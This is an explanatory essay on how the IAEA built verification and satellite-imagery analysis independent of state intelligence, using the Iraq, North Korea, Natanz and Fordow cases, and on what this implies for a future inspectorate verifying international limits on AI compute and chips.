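# How an International Inspectorate Builds Its Own Analysis, Independent of State Intelligence: The IAEA's Record and the Needs of an AI Verification Body

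## What is an international inspectorate, and what does it learn from governments?

An international inspectorate is a body that checks whether states comply with an agreement and reports what it finds. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957, which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does comparable work with about 100 inspectors. As of December 2026, artificial intelligence has no inspectorate, though researchers have sketched designs for one.

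An inspectorate may know less than some of the states it works with. A great power has spy satellites, intercepted communications and human agents, and the IAEA has none of these. When a finding rests on what such a state reports, other governments cannot check it, and the accused government can call it a political attack. Andersson Sundén and colleagues value a neutral secretariat partly because its findings are "harder to dismiss as politically motivated". How far that holds depends on where the secretariat gets its evidence.

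### Declarations and inspections

The IAEA's verification system is called safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state then makes declarations, which are formal statements of its nuclear material and of the design and operation of its facilities. Plant operators report to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA.

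In a booklet on safeguards, the IAEA (2007) compares an inspection to a bank audit. The inspector checks the plant's records against the state's report, then confirms that the material is there by counting items, measuring them with radiation detectors and taking samples. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors also check for borrowing, where a state moves material from one plant to another so that it gets counted twice. One remedy is to simultaneously inspect all the plants that could lend material.

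An audit of this kind can show that a declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true. It is much less able to show that the declaration is complete, meaning that the state declared everything it had to, because the records of a declared plant reveal little about an undeclared one. Until the early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on correctness. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme centred on a site that IAEA inspectors routinely visited. In February 1992 the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, affirmed that the IAEA has the right and the obligation to verify completeness as well.

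Some of the tools for that job needed new legal authority, so the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, on its exports of sensitive equipment, and on research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors gain short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site.

A state's legal commitments limit what the IAEA can conclude about it. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, the agency's staff can aim to conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Without the protocol, the conclusion covers only declared material. Even the broader conclusion rests on finding "no indication" of undeclared activity, which is only as reliable as the search. Judging whether a state has declared everything therefore depends on information from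 outside the declared plants, and governments have historically held much of that information.

### Three kinds of information

Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA’s Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges*, describe the work of the IAEA division that processes all this material. They divide it into three sets:

- What states declare: accounts of nuclear material, facility designs, additional protocol declarations and voluntary reports on trade.
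- What inspectors collect in the field: counts, measurements, camera records and environmental samples, which are dust, soil or swipes that laboratories analyse for traces of nuclear material.
- Everything else relevant to safeguards, including open-source information, which anyone may lawfully obtain or buy (scientific papers, company filings, trade records, commercial satellite images), and information that one state supplies about another.

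When information of that last sort concerns a possible violation, it is a tip. The United States gave one in 2008, when it told the IAEA that a building in Syria had been a nuclear reactor. Tips often come from national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems that a state uses to monitor an agreement. The government that owns the system decides what to pass on, when, and how much to reveal about how it knows.

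IAEA analysts bring the three sets together in what the agency calls a state evaluation. The premise is that a nuclear programme leaves signs, such as particular equipment, specialised materials, distinctive buildings and power supplies, and traces in the environment. Analysts check whether a state's declarations are consistent with each other, then compare them point by point with all the agency's other information. They write up the results in an internal report. A senior committee drawn from several departments reviews the report and makes the final decision on the conclusion that the IAEA reports each year.

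This sorting groups information by how it arrives, which is a poor guide to how far the IAEA depends on anyone. A journal article and an intelligence tip fall into the same set, even though any government can read the article and the government that supplied the tip may be the only one able to vouch for it.

### What an inspectorate can own or borrow

It helps to split independence into four parts. An inspectorate may own or borrow:

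- the sensor, meaning the device that makes the observation, such as a camera, a satellite or a laboratory instrument;
- the data, meaning the record itself and the right to keep it, recheck it and show it to others;
- the analyst, meaning the person who works out what the record shows;
- the judgement, meaning the decision on what it implies about a state's compliance.

The IAEA can rely on others for measurements and images and still judge the evidence itself. To take an environmental sample, an IAEA inspector wipes a cloth over a surface inside a plant. The IAEA may analyse the cloth in its own laboratory or send it to a qualified laboratory in a member state, which supplies the instrument and the technician. Even then, the sample still belongs to the IAEA, agency staff compare the result with their database of earlier particles, and an agency committee decides what follows. Similarly,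 the IAEA has its own unit to interpret satellite pictures but buys them from companies that governments license.

Some of the four parts matter more than others. An inspectorate can use a borrowed sensor if it can test the result against other evidence, for instance by sending portions of one sample to laboratories in different countries. Borrowed analysis is a greater problem, because even a committee with full legal authority to decide must trust someone else's interpretation of an image if nobody on its staff can interpret it.

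### How often treaties rely on inspectorates

The IAEA's arrangement is less typical of arms control than its fame suggests. The best evidence comes from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes how a working group led by the peace researcher Magnus Öberg developed a system for classifying the contents of disarmament agreements and applied it to agreements going back to 1817. The group first released the data in June 2024, with separate datasets for the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, their verification mechanisms, and the links between agreements. The enlarged Version 2, released in June 2025, holds 128 agreements in six linked datasets, according to a June 2026 analysis (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

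In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days studying these data for lessons about AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the verification data, which cover 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and sorted the mechanisms by who inspects. Most often the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, some thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other treaties create an organisation to inspect, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW, or give the task to an existing one, as the NPT did with the IAEA. Inspectors from either kind of organisation count as institutional.

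| | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Share with institutional inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses against interfering with national technical means | 10 | 0 |
| Clauses against concealment | 7 | 0 |

The percentages match 3 out of 61 and 18 out of 38, and the two totals add up to 99. So the unit is very probably the mechanism rather than the treaty, and a treaty with many inspection procedures counts for more than a treaty with one. The numbers are small and the work was done quickly, but a tenfold gap is hard to attribute to chance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the gap by coordination, since two states can manage to inspect each other but hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to organise. Even among the multilateral mechanisms, more than half have no institutional inspectors.

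A count of treaty clauses on national technical means shows only how often treaties legally protect this kind of monitoring. States also use satellites to watch parties to multilateral treaties. In the bilateral agreements, each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, which made the monitoring legitimate. This suited two parties that both had such systems. In a treaty with a hundred members, most have few or none, so they need either an inspectorate with its own evidence or a friendly state with satellites. Institutional inspectors do rely more on their own equipment. They use remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom the parties send to each other.

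A second team from the same event, Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored how demanding verification is in 31 agreements in *Trust but Quantify*. One of their six variables is inspector independence, meaning whether the parties or a third party carry out the oversight. This is a sensible variable to code from a treaty text, but it doesn't capture whose laboratory, satellite or tip the third party relies on.

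### What an AI agreement might limit

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) sorts possible agreements on AI into five families: sharing knowledge, sharing resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how states develop and use AI. An inspectorate would have most to do under agreements that regulate. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their approach centres on AI accelerators, or "AI chips", which are designed for the calculations behind AI models. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data or algorithms, and developers cannot do without them.

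An agreement could cap the compute used to train a single model, the size of a data centre, or the number of AI chips a state holds. These are related because training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the training actually uses, and the duration. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips need about 290 days. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from any draft treaty.) A cap on data centre size therefore slows training at any one site, and a cap on chips limits how much training a whole country can do in a year. But to enforce a cap on training compute, an inspectorate must know what a particular set of chips did last month, and it cannot learn that from the size of a data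 centre or the number of chips.

The distinction between correct and complete declarations also applies to AI. A state that declares 50,000 chips at a site and has 60,000 there has made an incorrect declaration. If it keeps the extra 10,000 in a building it never listed, the declaration is incomplete. If the agreement requires states to declare all their chips, either could be a violation even when the total is under the cap. A state could also declare everything honestly and still exceed the limit. Harder cases depend on how the agreement is worded. If a developer divides one training run among ten data centres, each below the threshold, the agreement has to specify whether their compute is counted together. Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over many sites will become practical with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small data centres too.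 They also assume that better algorithms may extract far more capability from the same compute, in which case a threshold fixed today would gradually stop covering the systems it was written for.

A large advantage of limits on quantity is that an inspectorate can check them without deciding whether a model is dangerous, a judgement that would be contestable every time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Under limits on quantity, inspectors have the narrower task of counting chips or FLOP, though the count is only a proxy for danger.

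Intelligence would also be less useful for learning what chips are computing than for finding undeclared data centres, which a tip might well expose, as it might an undeclared reactor. Harack and colleagues argue that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations from outside. States can use their own satellites and agents to learn broader facts, such as investment in chips and power supply. Evidence of what the chips were computing would mostly have to come from the inspected state's cooperation and from the hardware.

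### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

After President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would require using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and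 competition* (2026), which reports his remarks, also notes that President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice, and the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The chip dispute matters for verification because an inspectorate that counts chips would need both countries to give it access to the trade they are fighting over.

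On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check that developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The third comes closest to inspection, but the experts would check companies rather than states. The proposal includes no declarations by states, no numerical limits and no body to verify either. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the effort but warns that it needs the support of the United States and China.

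An agreement on a global AI organisation was also signed, China Daily reported in July (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). None of these initiatives has produced an inspectorate. Research is somewhat ahead of the diplomacy. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on how the two countries might verify each other's commitments on AI safety.

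## How have hidden nuclear programmes come to light?

An AI inspectorate has no record to examine, but the IAEA has a long one. Its best-known cases involve programmes that a state tried to hide. Each case required three steps, and the same people rarely did all three. Someone had to learn that a particular site deserved attention, someone had to confirm what the site was for, and someone had to persuade other governments, starting with the 35 on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

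### Iraq, 1991

Inspectors had routinely visited Tuwaitha, a site near Baghdad, to check two research reactors. In buildings they walked past, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium with enough of it can fuel a bomb. Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

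Intelligence agencies had also missed much of Iraq's programme. Its main method used calutrons, machines that bend a beam of uranium ions in a strong magnetic field to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. The United States had used them in the 1940s, and few experts expected anyone to try again. Davis and Kay call this a major error by national intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts alike. During the war, American planners suspected that a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, made centrifuges or missiles. A plane diverted from another mission hit its biggest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. That reaction convinced the Americans the site was important, though they still didn't know what it was.

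The ceasefire gave the IAEA far wider access than safeguards ever had. It also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a temporary body that handled Iraq's other banned weapons and could name extra sites for nuclear inspectors to visit. UNSCOM named Tarmiya, and the first IAEA team went there in May 1991. The team ruled out centrifuges and missiles but could not say what the plant did. Its leader, Demetrius Perricos, recounts what followed in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations among former inspectors. At headquarters, a veteran of the wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge sorted the team's photographs into two piles. The veteran said one pile showed where Iraq would enrich uranium to about 5 per cent and the other showed where it would enrich it further. A defector who fled Iraq during the inspection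 independently described a huge calutron project.

The inspectors still needed proof that Iraq could not explain away. In June an American satellite watched Iraqis dig large metal discs out of the sand and load them onto trucks. The US government sent a coded message to Kay, who was leading the second team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992). On 28 June his team arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards kept the team out but let some inspectors climb a water tower, and they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the compound and, while Iraqi security men shot at them, took photographs of the convoy, one of which showed a calutron magnet.

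Nine days later Iraq declared a large enrichment programme, which it still described as peaceful. On 18 July the Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, as the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records. Proof of a weapons programme came in September. Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* says that information from member states led a team to two office buildings in Baghdad. A Pentagon official said at the time that a defector had identified the exact room, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraqi officials seized the team's documents and returned an incomplete set, but some inspectors had hidden papers in their clothes, including a progress report from Iraq's bomb development plant.

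Through the 1990s the inspectors also used photographs from the U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's Iraq team, used them to prepare visits and to look for what he calls "capable sites", factories that could support a nuclear programme. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's interviews he says the team first asked governments to suggest such sites. Over time the IAEA's own analysts learned to pick some of them from the photographs. The United States still owned the aircraft, and its close involvement in the inspections later let it use them for espionage.

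### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992, more than six years after it joined the NPT. Myron Kratzer, an American who had helped negotiate the standard safeguards agreement, said in the panel discussion *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2005) that the United States had by then told the IAEA about what looked like a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. North Korea declared the building a "Radiochemical Laboratory" and said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium.

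The IAEA then did something that no government had done for it. Its inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant. North Korea agreed to the wiping voluntarily, apparently without knowing how much a laboratory could learn from a few particles. The results contradicted the declaration in three ways:

- Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have matching compositions, and these did not.
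- The wipes picked up kinds of plutonium that were absent from the product North Korea had declared.
- The particles came from three separations, carried out at different times. Laboratories can date a separation because one plutonium isotope steadily decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". In the same statement, published by the IAEA (1993), he acknowledged that the analysis proved there was undeclared plutonium but could not show whether it amounted to grams or kilograms, or where it was.

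Waste was the best thing to look for because it takes up far more space than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are about the size of a fist, but Blix put the waste from separating one kilogram at about 200 cubic metres. American satellite images showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon, which 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies as Building 500 and the "Old Waste Site". IAEA officials had been inside the first in September 1992 and had seen a single storey containing military equipment. Images taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the second site, the images showed workers covering the store with earth, planting trees and removing traces of the road. IAEA staff could judge this evidence for themselves because they knew an almost identical store at Tuwaitha.

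In February 1993 the Board met in closed session. Agency staff presented their measurements, then the satellite images. Rich Hooper, an IAEA official who worked on the case, told Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's panel that the pictures stunned some members into silence. Several had previously opposed any use of information from third parties, but the Board tacitly accepted it from then on. Norman Wulf, an American diplomat, said it was the first time in his experience that the United States had shown satellite images to a group of foreigners. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) calls the episode a useful precedent for access to national intelligence.

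The Board backed Blix's demand for a special inspection, which can take inspectors to places the state has not declared. North Korea refused, partly because the IAEA had used a third party's information, and accused agency officials of joining a plot against it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) replied that samples and North Korea's own statements had raised the doubts and that, given those doubts, the agency could not ignore information about the two sites. The IAEA could give this strong reply only because it had made its own discovery. If the case had begun with the American pictures, the accusation would have been much harder to rebut.

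The evidence persuaded the Board, which found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. But the Security Council did no more than "invite" North Korea to comply, and inspectors never got to sample the two suspected stores revealed by the images. The IAEA therefore confirmed that the declaration was false, but not what the stores contained.

Even then, people outside government could get some such pictures. Doyle reported in the *Independent* that researchers at King's College London bought commercial satellite images of Yongbyon for £1,500 each and traced the laboratory's construction by comparing images from 1986 and 1990.

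### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA had a legal right to look for undeclared material before 1991, but in practice it expected others to do so. Hooper told the 2005 panel that the negotiators of the standard agreement had assumed other governments would supply the information needed to justify a special inspection, but this "never happened". Tom Shea, a former IAEA official, remembered that the agency treated undeclared activities as a matter for national technical means. Davis and Kay add that IAEA directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies and would probably have rejected any intelligence they were offered.

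Member states were comfortable with this. Many feared that a false alarm would cut off their access to nuclear technology, and Hooper thought they had found an effective way to restrain the inspectors by keeping the budget small. Von Knebel writes in *Case Study* that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990. That describes the practice of the time, not the law. Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, and the Board needed no new rule to find a violation.

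After Iraq, Blix brought in outsiders, including Kratzer, to help review what had gone wrong. When the Board endorsed checks on completeness in February 1992, Kratzer and others insisted on the word "reaffirmed", so that no state could say it had never agreed to them. Hooper then ran a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which separated measures that existing agreements already allowed from those that needed new legal authority. The Board accepted the first group, which included wider environmental sampling, without dissent in June 1995. The second group had to be negotiated. Wulf, who led the negotiations for the United States, recalled that Germany, Spain, Italy, Japan and Belgium wanted firm protection for states' rights, while his side wanted aggressive inspection. The two main elements of the IAEA's draft, fuller declarations and access beyond declared plants, survived into the Model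 Additional Protocol of 1997.

The protocol closed the gap that Iraq had used. Inspectors who can enter every building on a nuclear site will probably notice a secret enrichment laboratory next to a reactor. Hooper concluded that a state with something to hide will now put it somewhere else. The protocol lets inspectors ask to take samples at a place the state has never listed, but they must first have a reason to choose it, which Hooper said "comes down to information". The state can also say it is unable to give access. Jill Cooley, then an IAEA director, said in 2005 that the agency had used this power fewer than five times, although it was making about 180 visits a year under additional protocols.

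Checking completeness therefore created a need for analysts to search papers, trade records and images for activity that the declaration leaves out. The work covers innocent states too. In Japan, the IAEA took years to follow up every inconsistency before it could conclude that there was no sign of undeclared activity. Baute, in *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue*, considers open-source and satellite analysis especially valuable for judging completeness.

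Tips created more work for the same staff. Under Programme 93+2, the Board expressly agreed that the IAEA could accept information from third parties. The agency would draw no safeguards conclusion from such information unless it could confirm it independently, but it could still act on a tip, for example by asking questions or requesting a visit. Kratzer thought that agency staff should examine each tip, preferably staff from countries other than the one that supplied it. The need for such checks became plain in 2003, when the IAEA found that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were forged. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, noted that member states supported the agency's broader role but had not provided enough money to carry it out without harming other safeguards work.

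### Natanz, 2002

Iran was a test of the new approach, though at first it had no additional protocol. In its 2007 booklet, the IAEA says only that "information came to light" in 2003 about undeclared material and activities. But the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had already told a Washington press conference in August 2002 about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. American intelligence was probably watching Natanz by then, and the source of the group's information is still disputed.

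The group described Natanz as a fuel production site, which was only roughly right. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. IAEA officials confirmed this when they visited in February 2003. They saw a pilot plant with more than 100 of a planned 1,000 centrifuges, and underground halls meant for over 50,000.

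Building the Natanz plant in secret was not clearly illegal. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to declare a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's own sampling exposed a more serious problem. Iran had said it developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium, but swipes from Natanz and from a Tehran workshop, Kalaye Electric, contained enriched particles. In October 2003 Iran admitted to tests at the workshop. Swipes can prove that enriched uranium was present but not who enriched it, and Iran blamed most of the highly enriched particles on contaminated imported parts. Later analysis of components from Pakistan tended to support that explanation.

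Persuading the Board took longer than confirming the site. The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. By then few doubted that Natanz existed or what it was for, but governments disagreed over how serious the breaches were and whether to involve the Security Council.

### Fordow, 2009

On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, without naming the place. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom, at a site now called Fordow. Their intelligence services had followed it for years, and American officials believed Iran had disclosed the plant because it knew they had discovered it. The three governments briefed the IAEA only the day before the announcement, so for years they had decided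 what the agency could investigate.

Inspectors visited in late October. They found halls for about 3,000 centrifuges but no centrifuges yet, and the layout matched the design information that Iran had supplied. Environmental sampling could reveal little because the plant had never operated. Kratzer had pointed out in 2005 that such sampling works only after nuclear material arrives at a site, and that inspectors would like to get there before then.

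The IAEA also checked Iran's dates. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant. The agency bought commercial satellite images and found construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Anyone could have ordered such images earlier, but they would have needed a reason to look at that mountain. In November the Board voted 25 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to urge Iran to suspend construction. China and Russia voted in favour.

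### Is finding harder than confirming?

In these four cases, governments, defectors or exiles pointed to the hidden sites before the IAEA did. The United States did the same in Syria. The IAEA did better at confirming what a site was for whenever its inspectors got inside, partly because finding a site means searching a whole country, while confirming its purpose means examining one place with people who know what to look for. The first team at Tarmiya lacked that knowledge until the man from Oak Ridge saw its photographs. In North Korea, inspectors knew what to look for but did not have the access they needed.

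The IAEA has made some discoveries itself, however. During the war Iraq moved spent reactor fuel from Tuwaitha to pools on a farm, and overhead surveillance missed the move. Perricos's team learned where the fuel was by persistently questioning Iraqi officials. The IAEA also discovered North Korea's undeclared plutonium, and later found undeclared experiments in Egypt through published papers. In each case the agency could check a declaration, a stock of material or a publication against other evidence. It has been much less successful at finding new buildings that no document mentions.

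Famous cases also make the agency look weaker than it is. When analysts notice an omission and the state corrects it, few people hear about it, and Cooley said that most states cooperated when analysts found omissions. Other programmes came to light because the state disclosed them. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, as SIPRI (2023) recounts, and Libya disclosed its programme in 2003. The IAEA's success rate at finding hidden programmes is unknown because nobody can count the ones that remain undiscovered.

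| Case | Who found the place | Who confirmed its purpose | What persuaded governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | US surveillance and defectors | IAEA teams, with help from an Oak Ridge veteran | Inspectors' photographs and Iraq's own admissions |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | US satellites | Nobody at the two waste sites; IAEA samples proved the declaration false | IAEA measurements, then US images |
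| Natanz, 2002 | Exiled opposition group; probably US intelligence earlier | Private analysts using commercial images, then IAEA visits | IAEA samples and Iran's own admissions |
| Fordow, 2009 | US, British and French intelligence | IAEA visit | Iran's letter, the three governments' announcement and the IAEA's report |

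## How did the IAEA build its own satellite imagery unit?

In the North Korean case the IAEA made its own measurements but relied on others for satellite images. In 1993 and 1994 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel that advises the Director General, recommended studying whether the agency could buy satellite photographs from companies, what they would cost and whether member states would accept the practice. Hans Blix defended the idea in April 1995 at the conference that extended the NPT indefinitely. He saw no reason for the agency to do without information that anyone could buy, and thought it best to get images from several sources or from an international satellite agency. No such satellite agency exists, so the IAEA began buying images commercially.

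### From feasibility studies to a blueprint

Research on satellite imagery for safeguards began in 1994 at King's College London, the Jülich research centre in Germany and the University of Bonn, partly under British and German programmes that support the IAEA. Jasani, Richter and colleagues report the results in *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*. They examined images of secretive sites, such as Israel's Dimona reactor and Russia's Kyshtym plutonium complex, and of well-documented ones, such as Sellafield in Britain and the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Well-documented sites are useful for practice because analysts can check their interpretations against known facts.

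Jasani and colleagues argued that secrecy kept the IAEA from analysing American intelligence on Iraq and North Korea in detail, whereas the agency could study commercial images freely. This is too sweeping for Iraq, since IAEA staff learned a good deal from the U-2 photographs. But those photographs came from one government and covered one country, while companies sold images of almost anywhere.

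But the images on sale were not very detailed. The usual measure of detail is ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, gives a resolution of 80 metres for the first Landsat satellite, which the United States launched in 1972, and 10 metres for France's SPOT-1 of 1986. At 10 metres a large truck takes up about one pixel, so an analyst can see a nuclear complex under construction but not what arrives at its gate. By the late 1990s Russia was selling images with a resolution of about 2 metres. On 24 September 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched Ikonos, which had a resolution of about 1 metre, enough to show the same truck as a row of a dozen pixels. Lafitte, Johnson and three colleagues (2021), all of whom worked at the IAEA, call Ikonos the first commercial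 satellite suited to safeguards in *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs*.

Sweden paid for a detailed plan, which Christer Andersson of the Swedish company SSC Satellitbild wrote in close contact with agency staff. It appeared in January 2000 as *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation Blueprint of Commercial Satellite Imagery*. The company modelled three sizes of unit and treated the middle one as its main case.

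| | Reduced | Middle | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks a year | about 80 | about 145 | about 190 |
| Images a year | 121 | 244 | 297 |
| Price per image | $3,675 | $3,701 | $3,473 |
| Total cost a year | $841,000 | $1,437,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Share of the 1996 safeguards budget | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Images would take about $900,000 of the middle unit's budget and analysis about $430,000. Equipment would take only $50,000 a year, including three PCs with 500-megahertz processors, 400 gigabytes of shared storage, a light table and a table for tracing old maps. A typical task would take one analyst most of a week, so the number of analysts would limit the unit's output more than anything else. The company thought the IAEA might as well hire an outside firm if it could spare fewer than three analysts.

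The plan divided the work among the four people. One would compile "dossiers" on particular questions about a site, and another would prepare maps and pictures for inspectors. A third would watch for changes and undeclared activity, and the fourth would buy the images, run the library and lead the team. Only one person would therefore look for undeclared activity, covering about 40 areas a year, which is enough to follow up suspicions but far too few to search whole countries.

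SSC Satellitbild advised the agency to build the unit slowly. Three pilot studies would fill the first six to twelve months and cost about $167,000. One or two years of testing would follow, and full operation would begin after three years. Analysts would start by checking information the agency already held, because inspectors could use the results at once and respond to them. The harder work of detecting undeclared sites would come later.

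The company was in the satellite image business itself, so it may have had a commercial interest in one of its recommendations. It wanted suppliers to choose the images, correct them and guarantee cloud-free coverage, at an extra cost of about 30 per cent. This would spare a small team a lot of routine work, but it would also leave more of the early decisions about the evidence to the people selling it.

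### What the IAEA built

The agency founded its Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit in 2001. Under the timetable in the IAEA blueprint, the work would still have been in its pilot or testing stage, though a unit can be formally established well before it works at full capacity. Pabian describes the unit as an independent capability to analyse images and combine them with other sources, including information from third parties.

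The company had left open whether the inspection divisions should share one unit or have one each. Separate units would make it easier to keep one state's information away from staff working on another. A shared unit would be cheaper and would pool everyone's experience. The IAEA set up a single unit.

The public figures for the actual unit are much less detailed than those for the planned one, and the most precise come from an emergency. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) reports that the IAEA began collecting images of Japanese nuclear sites on the afternoon of the March 2011 earthquake and had acquired 157 by the end of May. That is nearly three times the rate at which the planned middle unit would have bought images of the whole world. But 130 of the 157 were donated through a crisis service, so the agency probably paid for no more than 27. The unit could work quickly when images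 were free, but these figures are little guide to an ordinary year. The plan of 2000, though now a quarter of a century old, remains the most detailed public account of regular staffing and spending.

The images in the 2021 paper by Lafitte and colleagues are credited to Maxar and Planet in the United States, Airbus in Europe, SI Imaging Services in South Korea, e-GEOS in Italy and ICEYE in Finland. An image credit does not prove that a supplier has a standing contract with the IAEA, but the range of suppliers is consistent with Blix's wish for several sources. Analysts also use free, less detailed images from the American Landsat and European Sentinel-2 satellites.

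By 2021 the IAEA, once short of images, had too many. Lafitte and colleagues warned that it lacked the money and computers to handle the growing number. Analysts used to examine every image in full, including the land around the site they had been asked about, and often noticed related activity there. Now they have to concentrate on selected spots and may miss such activity. The 2021 paper suggests that machine learning could pick out the most relevant images and flag changes. Such software finds what it has been trained to find, so it may not replace an analyst who notices that something looks odd.

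### What each kind of image shows

Ordinary optical images record reflected sunlight. At a resolution of half a metre or better, analysts can measure the height and volume of buildings, tell casks from cylinders or shipping containers, and count them. Water flowing from an outlet, a plume over a cooling tower or a full car park suggests that a plant is working. The best commercial images in 2021 had a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Maxar also sells a version that software has sharpened to 15 centimetres, but the software estimates the extra detail, which matters if the image is used as evidence.

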